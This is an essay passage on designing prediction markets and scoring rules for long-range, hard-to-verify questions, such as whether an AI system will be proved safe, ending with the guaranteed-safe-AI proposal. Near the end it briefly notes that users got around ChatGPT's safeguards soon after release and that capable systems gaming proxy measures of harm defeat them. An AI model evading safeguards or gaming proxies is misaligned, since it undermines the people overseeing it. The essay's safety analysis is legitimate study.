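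*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the most fully worked-out design. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees every earlier report, and reports a probability. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability. The last report then stands in for the true answer, because the last forecaster has seen all the other reports and should know the most.

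The sponsor pays each forecaster for improving on the report before hers. If the previous report was p, hers is q and the last one is r, then

payment = r · ln(q/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This payment is the difference between two cross-entropies. The cross-entropy of r and q measures how badly q predicts an event whose probability is r, so a forecaster earns money if her report predicts such an event better than the previous report did. In an ordinary market with this payment rule, r would be 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead of this payment.

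Suppose the claim is "no input ever makes this system do X", and each forecaster runs a private test. The test gives an encouraging result with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false, so an encouraging result doubles the odds that the claim is true and a discouraging one halves them. The forecast starts at 50%, the sponsor pays $100 times the formula's value, and k is 2. The market happens to stop after six reports.

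| Forecaster | Test result | Report | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | encouraging | 67% | $14.91 |
| 2 | encouraging | 80% | $4.37 |
| 3 | discouraging | 67% | −$4.37 |
| 4 | encouraging | 80% | $4.37 |
| 5 | encouraging | 89% | flat fee |
| 6 | discouraging | 80% | flat fee |

The third forecaster reported honestly and lost money. But when she reported, she expected the final report to be 67% on average, which made her expected earnings $4.87 for an honest report and nothing for repeating the previous report of 80%.

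In this example, the sponsor pays $19.28 plus two flat fees. If the market starts at 50%, the sponsor will never pay more than $69.31 plus the fees, however long it runs. Srinivasan and colleagues show that people could also trade shares under the same rule. A YES share would then pay the value of the last forecast, here 80 cents, instead of a dollar or nothing.

### When honesty is the best strategy

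Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that no forecaster can expect to gain by lying as long as all the others are honest. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. All forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other.
2. They would all agree on the probabilities if they had the same information.
3. Different private information leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out from a report what its author saw.
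4. Once the true answer is fixed, one forecaster's information is independent of another's, like the results of separate tests.
5. Nobody's information is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong. In particular, anything a forecaster might observe has at least some minimum probability whether the claim is true or false.

The flat fee exists because a forecaster can influence the report that determines her payment. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast stands at 50% and a forecaster's information lowers her estimate to 49%, though other information could have raised it to 99%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing. If he is the last, an honest report earns her about two cents on the scale used above. If she claims 99%, he believes her and reports about 99% himself, and she earns $64.

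With the flat fee, at least k people report after anyone whose payment depends on the last report, and their independent information reduces the effect of a lie on that report. In the example with the tests, suppose the forecast stands at 33% and a forecaster lowers her own estimate to 20% after a discouraging result. If the last forecaster copied her, she would earn $4.37 by reporting 20% and $5.89 by pretending that the result was encouraging and reporting 50%. If the last forecaster had run one test of his own, she would earn only $3.58 on average by lying.

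Removing the temptation takes more tests when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for k that is supposed to work for any current forecast, and for these tests it gives six. A direct calculation shows that six is too few when the forecast is 1.5%. A forecaster with a discouraging result then expects to earn 23 cents by reporting it honestly and 31 cents by pretending it was encouraging. The gain is tiny, but the forecast could easily be that low for a proof that few people expect.

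### Reciprocal scoring

A sponsor can also ask people to predict each other's forecasts directly. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams that cannot see each other's work. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, her best estimate of their median is her best estimate of the truth.

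A forecaster might also expect the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. They win the prize whichever number they share. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too to match her forecast.

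The best-known use of the method is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-range questions) and 89 experts. The organizers could wait for the answers to near-term questions, but on long-range ones, such as the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and the organizers could score those predictions immediately.

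Reciprocal scoring works best if the sponsor knows whose forecasts to use as the target, and the tournament has not shown whose those are. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so a sponsor couldn't use the results to choose between optimists and pessimists as the reference group. Median forecasts did much better than individual ones, which is some support for using a median as the target.

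### The Bayesian truth serum

Under the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents state what they believe and predict how others will answer. They earn a reward for accurate predictions and a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts answer "yes, someone will verify this system" and the group had predicted about 20%, everyone who said yes earns the bonus. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do, so a respondent should expect her own true opinion to be the one that the group underestimates.

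The original truth serum needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a survey of more than 25 such methods, finds that most experiments on the truth serum didn't explain it to participants. Researchers just told them that honest answers would earn the most. That claim does make people more honest, but it would probably work equally well if no formula were used to set the payments.

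### What the experiments found

To test whether a market can do without the truth, researchers use questions whose answers they know and compare payment rules.

*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared an ordinary market with three alternatives. One paid the closing price at a fixed time, another the closing price at a random time, and the third an average of all prices weighted by trading volume. The alternatives forecast almost as well as the ordinary market, and people traded in much the same way until the last few hours. However, Lehmann points out that the four groups had only 78 participants in total, and that the three alternatives did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. If the traders knew nothing about the answers, the experiment can't show which rule best draws out what people know.

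Two later experiments gave participants evidence about the answer. In the first, reported in *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018), six people estimated the share of black balls in an urn from random draws that arrived once a minute. In each of ten rounds, three traded in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one, which paid according to its closing price. Both markets closed at an unannounced time one to two minutes after the fifth draw.

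The average squared error of the final prices was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% although only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that 20 markets are too few for statistical conclusions. They interviewed the participants afterwards, and four of the six could clearly explain how the two kinds of market differed.

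Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, repeated the comparison in a randomized trial with people from an online panel, and again the two kinds of market were about equally accurate. Participants traded with play money, and the best trader received a small bonus. Lehmann notes that very few participants passed a check of their understanding of the rules. Those who didn't realize they were in a self-resolving market would have traded as if it were an ordinary one.

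The largest test of reciprocal scoring had 1,284 participants from the same online panel, who made forecasts in ten tasks. Karger and colleagues paid one group according to the true outcomes, paid another for predicting superforecasters' forecasts, and gave a third no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were more accurate than the third, with no statistically significant difference between the first two. But an amateur may well treat a superforecaster's opinion as the nearest thing to the truth, and Lehmann doubts that the result carries over to two teams of equal skill predicting each other.

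Lehmann also describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that measured effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. They could first draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. People betting on the truth did the most extra tasks, those betting on each other's answers did fewer, and those on a fixed payment did the fewest. The researchers explained the rewards in full, so this is better evidence than most that paying people based on their peers' answers can make them look for information, though it motivates them less than paying them based on the truth.

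Such payments can also make people less honest. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants repeatedly received a signal and earned money if their reports matched in certain ways. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than true ones, while a comparison group that received a fixed payment was more honest. Coordinating was easy because the game had only two possible reports, gave participants many rounds to learn, and displayed the possible earnings.

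### A replication market that settled on its own prices

Forsell and colleagues ran a prediction market that paid traders before the outcomes were known. They invited psychologists to bet on which published findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large project to repeat psychology experiments. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. None of the psychologists objected. When the replications were finished, they showed that the market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly.

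Lehmann explains that this episode isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the psychologists believed while trading that the actual replications would determine their payments. They had the usual reason to bet on the truth, and the rule changed too late to affect their trades. The episode shows only that traders may accept such a settlement as fair. If organizers did this often, traders would begin to expect it and bet on the closing price from the start.

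### Nothing underneath the price

Lehmann's main objection to a self-resolving market, which pays its own closing price, is that it is "a bubble without a fundamental value". A trader who knows that the crowd is wrong can bet against it in an ordinary market and wait for the outcome, but in a self-resolving market she needs the crowd to change its mind before trading stops.

Suppose the forecast for a claim stands at 80%, but a forecaster has good reason to believe 30%. With the payments used above, reporting 30% in an ordinary market would earn her $125 if the claim is false and cost her $98 if it is true. In a self-resolving market where the last report is 80%, she would lose $53 whether the claim is true or false. If she expects the others to stay at 80%, she does better to report 80% too. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compare this danger to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people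 try to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

Somebody who wants a particular forecast could also push the price there. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a post on McCluskey's blog, argues that honest traders can't count on a profit from pushing it back when the closing price alone determines payouts. Ending the market at random helps because a manipulator can't be sure of reporting last. If five of fifty forecasters are manipulators, there is about a 10% chance that one of them makes the report that determines everyone's payment. They may also mislead honest forecasters who report after them.

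One reply comes from the design of Srinivasan and colleagues, in which forecasters who repeat the previous report earn nothing because they haven't improved on it. That removes most of the incentive to agree mindlessly. But if the first forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 90% and everyone after her repeats it, she earns $37 no matter how wrong 90% is.

The zero payment also doesn't stop people from agreeing to reverse the meaning of the question. If everyone reported 30% when they believed 70%, and the forecast started at 50%, they would earn as much as honest forecasters. If the sponsor instead pays sooner, by comparing each report with the one a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters can earn unlimited amounts by alternating between 0% and 100%. Comparing every report with the same last report prevents this by limiting what the sponsor can lose.

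Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply that people need something to coordinate on, and that the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. They therefore expect traders to take the question at face value and bet on what they think is true. One of their participants similarly reported using the draws from the urn in both kinds of market because it wasn't clear what else to do. The researchers add that stock markets work well although no final event reveals the correct price of a share. But a share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits, and nothing comparable backs a self-resolving contract. Participants in a ten-minute experiment also have little time to find a better strategy than honesty.

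Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their own mechanism experimentally. The markets in the urn experiments paid forecasters according to a closing price, but didn't pay the last few forecasters the fixed fee that the proof of honesty relies on.

### When the question is about a proof

Forecasts about a proof fit the assumptions badly. One assumption is that forecasters have independent information, but people following an attempt to verify an AI system mostly read the same papers and hear about the same failures. Evidence that everyone knows to be public does no harm, because it is already in the starting forecast, but someone who has nothing else can't improve that forecast. The last person to report may therefore know no more than the first.

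Overlapping evidence does more harm when forecasters don't realize that it overlaps. Suppose five forecasters have read the same encouraging preprint, which should double the odds once. If each assumes the others haven't seen it and doubles the odds, the forecast rises from 50% to 97% instead of 67%. If the last report is also 97%, the sponsor pays them for the mistake.

Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem assumes perfectly rational forecasters, who would already know whether a fixed model with finitely many inputs has the property, just as they would know every digit of π. Real forecasters don't know, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. It applies more naturally to whether somebody will publish a proof within ten years, because that also depends on what people choose to do.

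Now suppose the forecast stands at 40% and a forecaster with a finished proof reports 99%. Her proof exceeds the limit on how strong a piece of information may be, because a false claim can't have a valid proof. Other forecasters can't tell whether she has a proof, a hunch or a reason to manipulate the market. If they ignore her and the last report is 40%, she loses $209. If she publishes the proof before they report and it persuades them to finish at 99%, she gains $86. A self-resolving market can therefore reward a proof that people can check quickly, but it penalizes a forecaster who reports what she knows and keeps the proof secret.

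Reciprocal scoring gives the holder of a secret proof even less reason to be honest. Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters will ignore information they don't expect the other team to have, and they recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A 10% chance may be realistic for an article in an obscure language. But if each member has only a 0.1% chance of finding the same unpublished proof, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 95%. The prover would then earn the most by predicting the opinion of people who don't have the proof.

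To connect the market to the truth, a sponsor could add a rule that if the body named in the criteria accepts a proof or a counterexample before the market stops, that result replaces the last report. Lehmann recommends comparing forecasts with the truth whenever possible, and notes that even a small chance of this can keep people honest. In theory the rule would not distort the forecasts, because an honest last forecaster who had seen an accepted proof would report almost 100% anyway. In practice, it would give someone who disagrees with the crowd a chance of being proved right. For this to matter, the market would have to run long enough for a proof to arrive, so forecasters would again have to wait for their money.

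## Whether rewards survive a long wait

Suppose a contract pays in five years on whether someone has verified a certain AI system by then. Everyone agrees that the chance of this is 2%, and money invested elsewhere earns 5% a year. A dollar paid in five years is worth 1/1.05⁵, or about 78 cents, today. A NO share has a 98% chance of paying that dollar, so nobody will pay more than about 77 cents for it. A YES share is worth at most 1.6 cents.

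Now suppose YES trades at 10 cents, which every trader knows is five times too high. To push the price down, someone has to buy NO at 90 cents. A thousand NO shares cost $900 and will pay $980 on average after five years, but $900 invested elsewhere would grow to $1,149 in that time. A trader therefore does better by leaving the price uncorrected, and the same is true at any YES price between 1.6 and 23 cents.

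Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived this band in general. Let β be what a dollar invested elsewhere grows to by the settlement date, and q the chance that traders give to YES. Nobody gains by buying either side while the YES price p satisfies

q/β < p < 1 − (1 − q)/β.

The band is 1 − 1/β wide whatever the chance is, so its width depends only on the wait and on what money earns elsewhere. With a 2% chance and a 5% return, it grows like this:

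| Time to settlement | Most a YES buyer will pay | Most a NO buyer will pay | YES prices that nobody gains by correcting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.9¢ | 93.3¢ | 1.9¢ to 6.7¢ |
| 5 years | 1.6¢ | 76.8¢ | 1.6¢ to 23.2¢ |
| 10 years | 1.2¢ | 60.2¢ | 1.2¢ to 39.8¢ |
| 20 years | 0.8¢ | 36.9¢ | 0.8¢ to 63.1¢ |
| 40 years | 0.3¢ | 13.9¢ | 0.3¢ to 86.1¢ |

With forty years to go, a YES price of 80 cents is compatible with everyone believing that the chance is 2%.

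The band applies only to people putting in new money. Someone who already owns YES shares and thinks the chance is 2% will sell them for 10 cents, so selling by such holders can still lower an inflated price until they run out of shares. Buyers also still have reason to correct a price that is far too low. If the chance is really 40% and YES costs 10 cents, a buyer can expect a return of about 32% a year.

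The band also narrows as the deadline approaches. In the example, buying NO at 90 cents starts to beat 5% a year about 21 months before settlement. A trader could buy earlier and plan to sell once the price of NO rises, but she would earn nothing until other traders had a reason to bid it up. An open-ended contract has no deadline, so buying NO may never beat 5% a year.

Within the band, prices tend to lean towards 50 cents. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributes this to the unequal amounts of money at risk on the two sides. If a YES share worth 20 cents sells for 18, a buyer gains 11%. If it sells for 22, a trader who bets against it pays 78 cents for a NO share worth 80 and gains less than 3%. When money is tied up for years, traders may accept 11% but not 3%. The price of an unlikely proof should therefore be too high more often than too low.

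### How long-range prices have turned out

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an early online exchange, with about 513,000 trades. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The errors were larger when more than 100 days remained. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have earned 9.55% on the later half of the markets, but a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

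More recent data show a similar pattern. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades on Polymarket and the CFTC-regulated market Kalshi. Le summarizes the pricing errors with a slope, which is the power to which the quoted odds must be raised to give roughly the true odds. A slope of 1 means that prices match outcomes. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a chance of about 14%, if prices have no general tilt towards YES or NO.

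More than a month out, the slope was 1.73 for politics, 1.36 for cryptocurrency and 0.96 for entertainment. Even in the last hour, when waiting costs almost nothing, political prices had a slope of 1.34, so something besides the wait must be distorting them.

Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from mistaken beliefs, using Polymarket shares priced at 90 cents or more in 4,273 markets. For every extra 100 days until settlement, the gap between what these shares eventually paid and what they cost grew by about 1.7 cents. Correcting the prices for an estimated cost of waiting shrank that growth by 48% to 88%. However, their sample excluded markets in which the price later reversed sharply, so the remaining favourites look safer than they would have looked to a trader at the time.

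Evidence on unlikely outcomes is less consistent. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades. Shares bought for less than 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, though the margin of error includes zero. The result is a 6% loss if every market counts equally, but a 4% gain if every group of related markets does. In technology, the category closest to questions about AI, the loss was about 20% whether every dollar or every market counts equally.

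Shares bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.83% per dollar. Money invested elsewhere at 5% a year would earn that in two months, so the gain may only compensate buyers for waiting. But longshots did no better in markets where traders can recover part of their collateral early, which suggests that locked-up money is not the main cause of losses on longshots.

In all these data, distant events involve a longer wait, but people also usually know less about them. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, removed this difference in knowledge by simulating the market. Ten AI traders, each with $10,000 of simulated money, bet on an event with a true chance of 5% or 95%. Each saw a private sample of 200 random draws as evidence. They knew whether the market would settle in four days or two years, and could invest the rest of their money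 elsewhere.

When positions earned no interest, the average error in the final price was 2.0 percentage points if the market settled in four days and 2.8 if it settled in two years. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about six points. Traders responded to the longer wait mainly by investing less. They held 75% of their wealth in the market when it settled in four days and 17% when it settled in two years.

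The small error is compatible with the price band, which runs from 4.6 to 12 cents for a 5% chance and a safe return of 8% over the two years. A wrong price inside the band can last, but something has to push the price there first. Maresca's traders had good evidence and no reason to favour either side, whereas a market on an AI system will attract enthusiasts and perhaps the system's developer. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in 817 Manifold markets to see how long the effect on prices persisted. Prices moved back fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that.

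Some results favour long-range markets. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, found that a market on US presidential elections beat opinion polls both at longer horizons and on the eve of the vote. Polls are easy to beat, though, because they measure how people would vote now. Graefe and Weinhardt (2008), in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets*, found that markets gave results similar to those of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several anonymous rounds. This agreement with experts doesn't show that the markets were accurate.

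No evidence covers a wait anywhere near the decades that a proof might take. The longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days, and Le's last category includes everything beyond a month. Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years and got errors of more than 30 points for likely and unlikely events, which seems implausible. Nobody has tested the band calculated for a wait of twenty years.

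### Interest on open positions

The band disappears if a platform pays traders as much on their positions as their money could earn elsewhere. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions in October 2024, according to its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. Kalshi's help page lists a rate of 3.50%, which requires a minimum balance and can change at any time. Maresca recorded 3.25% in February 2026.

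Polymarket lists a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year in certain markets only. It samples the value of each trader's positions once an hour and pays the reward daily from its own treasury. It can change the rate or limit the total it pays. According to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025), the reward started with selected long-dated political markets, so a contract on whether an AI system will be proved safe would not automatically qualify.

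Interest from the platform helps considerably even if the rate is lower than money earns elsewhere. Suppose the platform pays 3.5% a year on the market value of each position in the five-year contract, while money elsewhere earns 5%. If the price stays where it is, a NO buyer can pay up to 90.5 cents instead of 77, and the band shrinks from 1.6–23 cents to 1.8–9.5 cents. This assumes the rate stays at 3.5% for five years, which neither platform promises.

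In Maresca's simulation, paying interest at the safe rate removed about 83% of the extra error caused by the two-year wait, and the share of wealth in the market rose from 17% to 62%. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell was still 2.3 cents, compared with 1.1 cents in the short markets that paid interest. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This is what one would expect if interest helps, but the two platforms also differ in users, fees and subjects.

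Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-range prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that people who enjoy betting want their money back so that they can bet again. A skilled trader who makes 2% on each trade also earns over 10% from five short ones, so she won't tie up her money for years to earn a bank's interest rate. Antweiler proposes that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio that suits each trader's appetite for risk. This goes further than Hanson's proposal to lock up shares in a fund, because traders can choose different funds.

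Paying interest in only some markets may also backfire. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can buy both YES and NO in an eligible Polymarket market and collect 4% whatever the outcome. She may then demand more than 4% before betting in an ineligible market, which would widen the band there. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

Paying interest on market value is circular for an open-ended contract. If the system has the property, a NO share on "someone will verify this system" is worth only the interest it earns, and that interest depends on the share's price. The share earns the same percentage at 60 cents as at 20, so the interest gives traders no reason to prefer one price to the other. A fixed payment of five cents a year on each NO share avoids this problem.

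A sponsor who wants an accurate price could pay the interest herself. She would have to set aside about $21,600 to pay 5% a year on the collateral behind 100,000 pairs of shares in a five-year contract, or about $85,800 for a forty-year one.

### Loans, released collateral and paid offers

Manifold lends traders mana, its play money, against positions that have not yet resolved, so that one slow market doesn't stop them from betting in others. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader who wanted the market to settle early added, "With loans, I lose little if this market doesn't resolve soon". Another trader offered to buy 10,000 mana's worth of YES and explained, "Loans are back, baby." Manifold had evidently withdrawn the loans for a time, so somebody betting on a distant proof can't rely on them.

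A loan lets a trader make another bet while the first is still open, though it doesn't make a correct bet pay more. Lending is easy with play money, but a platform that lent real dollars would lose them whenever a borrower bet wrongly and couldn't repay.

In markets where exactly one of several answers will be right, Polymarket can release some collateral without lending anything. Suppose a market on the date of a proof offers "by 2030", "2031 to 2035" and "later or never". At most one of the first two answers can be right, so a trader who holds one NO share in each is sure of at least one dollar. Polymarket lets her exchange the two shares for that dollar and a YES share in "later or never", so she has the dollar immediately and only the YES share stays tied up until the market resolves.

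The saving grows with the number of answers. If a dollar guaranteed in five years sells for 78 cents today, so does a single NO share that is sure to pay out then. By Gebele and Matthes's formula, seven such shares, each on a different answer in a market with eight, are worth about 97 cents each, because a trader can convert them into six dollars now and one dollar in five years. A contract with only YES and NO doesn't have this benefit, so a market that divides "when will someone prove it?" into date ranges may produce better prices than one that asks whether someone will prove it by a single date.

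Polymarket also subsidizes liquidity, the ease with which people can trade. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who leave offers open close to the middle of the current price range, which Polymarket wants them to do throughout a market's life. This makes even a slow market cheaper to trade in, and the payments come long before settlement. But they reward offers near the current price, whether or not that price is right. If the chance is 2% and YES stands at 10 cents, someone who offers to buy at 9 and sell at 11 helps keep the price at 10.

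### Points instead of money

Sites that award points, such as Metaculus, don't lock up money, so the price band doesn't arise. Forecasters still wait for their scores, and the scoring rule determines whether they gain by updating their forecasts in the meantime.

If a site scores only a forecaster's last forecast, she can ignore the question for twenty years and copy the consensus just before it closes. She has no reason to update her forecast if the site scores only her first one. The site can avoid both problems by averaging her score over every day the question is open, but each update then affects her score less the longer the question runs.

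Suppose a proof arrives after twenty years. A forecaster gives it a 10% chance for the first ten years, then sees a breakthrough and gives it 60% from then on. Her daily Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.16, and her average over the twenty years is 0.485. If she notices the breakthrough a year late, her average worsens by only 0.03, to about 0.52. On a question that runs for two years, the same delay would worsen her average by 0.33.

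The Brier score gives little reward for careful forecasts of unlikely events, even when the answer comes quickly. If the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% can expect to score only 0.0009 better than one who says 5%. Yet a government planning for a proof might care a great deal about that difference.

*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a platform that would forecast the state of the world in 2050, argues that the incentive to forecast approaches zero if scores come only at the end. It compares forecasters to futures traders, who settle their gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. The platform would score long-range forecasts periodically, using intermediate indicators and the consensus of later forecasters. Scoring people against a later consensus has the same weaknesses as self-resolving markets. An indicator such as "someone verifies a model one-tenth this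 size by 2029" has a true answer, but a good score on it is only indirect evidence that someone can forecast the larger proof.

A series of contracts with yearly deadlines is a simpler way to reward forecasters for updating, because a forecaster who notices a breakthrough a year late can score badly for the whole of the next contract. But a forecaster with a correct view about the 2040s still gets no credit for it until then.

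### Markets that end without an answer

Some markets never resolve YES or NO. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, counted how often this happens on Manifold. They collected the site's markets in October 2026 and looked at 87,457 that had at least two traders, closing dates before July 1 and questions about events outside their creators' own lives. Of these, 90.8% had resolved YES or NO. Creators or the site had cancelled 4.6% and resolved 1.8% to a probability, and 2.8% were still unresolved almost four months or more after their closing dates.

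Kalshi does better. In Le's data, 98.6% of the markets past their closing date had a definite yes-or-no result. The figure was lowest for politics, at 94.1%.

The risk of cancellation doesn't necessarily lower what traders will pay for a dated contract by much. On Manifold, 9.2% of markets failed to resolve YES or NO. If the five-year contract has the same chance of ending in a refund without interest, the most a NO buyer will pay falls only from 77 to 75 cents. A market that stays unresolved is worse for traders, because they don't get their money back.

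These figures don't measure how often an open-ended contract would go unanswered. Chen and colleagues counted only markets whose closing dates had passed, and the oldest market they collected dates from 2021. In their main comparison sample, half of the markets on outside events closed within about 33 days of opening. Manifold's market on whether P equals NP closes in the year 3000, so it can't appear in such a count until then. The 2.8% measures how often nobody settles a question that is already due, but an open-ended question on a proof may never become due.

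### Platforms and people that disappear

The platform may also fail before the proof arrives. Intrade, the source of Page and Clemen's data, stopped trading in March 2013, two months before the journal issue with their article came out.

Suppose a platform has a 2% chance each year of collapsing and losing its customers' deposits. Its chance of surviving is 90% over five years and 45% over forty. In the five-year example, the most a NO buyer will pay falls from 77 to 69 cents, and the top of the price band rises from 23 to 31. Paying 5% interest no longer closes the band, since the trader could earn 5% elsewhere without the risk. The platform would have to pay about 7% to make up for the risk, and a platform in trouble is unlikely to keep paying that much.

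Resolving a question also depends on the people who wrote it. The Manifold market on the Math Olympiad was based on a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and it was to resolve when either of them acknowledged that an AI had won a gold medal. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the problems from the 2024 Olympiad, which had already taken place. Christiano settled the matter by explaining in the discussion that the AI had to exist before the competition. If the dispute had arisen forty years later, traders might have had only the original wording to go by.

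Manifold had also taken over managing and resolving that question, so it didn't depend on the creator's account staying active. The writer of a long-running contract can plan for their own absence by naming an institution as judge, and a second one in case the first closes. But somebody has to pay the institution to stay ready, and it may change its standards or lose the staff who understood the question.

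Polymarket keeps collateral in programs on a blockchain instead of in a company account, so the money could outlast the company. But it would reach the winners only if somebody proposed an outcome, enough token holders remained to vote on any dispute, and the digital dollars in the contract were still worth a dollar.

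## What would count as a proof that an AI system is safe

A contract can pay out on the wrong question even if traders wait and the platform survives. People who ask whether an AI system will be proved safe usually want to know whether it could do serious harm. A proof assistant can only check an exact statement, which can easily fail to capture what its writer meant.

The password example has this problem. "The model's output never contains this password, whatever the input" is false of almost any chatbot without a filter, because a user can type the password and ask the model to repeat it. The market would resolve NO even though nothing had leaked. Excluding inputs that contain the password hardly helps, since the user can type it in two halves and ask the model to join them. A stricter specification would require the model to give exactly the same answers whatever the password is, but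 then a harmless change of one word in one answer would count as a failure.

### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that such guarantees are achievable. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

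Their guarantee combines a specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. A rule against injuring people needs a world model because the injury happens after the output has left the computer, while a rule about passwords doesn't because it concerns only the output. For a self-driving car, the world model would have to cover the road, the weather and how pedestrians behave.

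Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't replace such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

The paper grades each part of the guarantee. Specifications run from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything that people might want in every situation. A handwritten specification of one limited property is level 3. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the paper counts level 8 and above as strong. Only some of these strong guarantees are proofs that failure is impossible. Others show that the probability of failure is below some limit, or measure how much of the system's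 behaviour a test has covered so far. A contract on whether an AI system will be "guaranteed safe" would therefore need to name a level, or traders could disagree about whether it should resolve YES when the chance of disaster is shown to be below 0.1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person's life. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. Measurable stand-ins for harm tend to fail once a capable system starts optimizing for them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help people write and criticize specifications. Some useful specifications are also fairly easy to write, such as one requiring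 that a DNA synthesizer be unable to make pathogens on a list.

Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. The paper answers that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound can fall quickly. If ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second, the bound is about 35% after 12 days.

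Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out elaborate dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That is a good reason to prefer a written model, but the guarantee still depends on the assumptions being correct.

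Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of the difficulty by not trying to verify large neural networks. They consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify, and expect the verified systems to be mostly ordinary programs. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms, write the programs and find the proofs, and the hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. Under this plan, a market on "an AI system will be proved safe" might resolve YES because of a program that contains no neural network.

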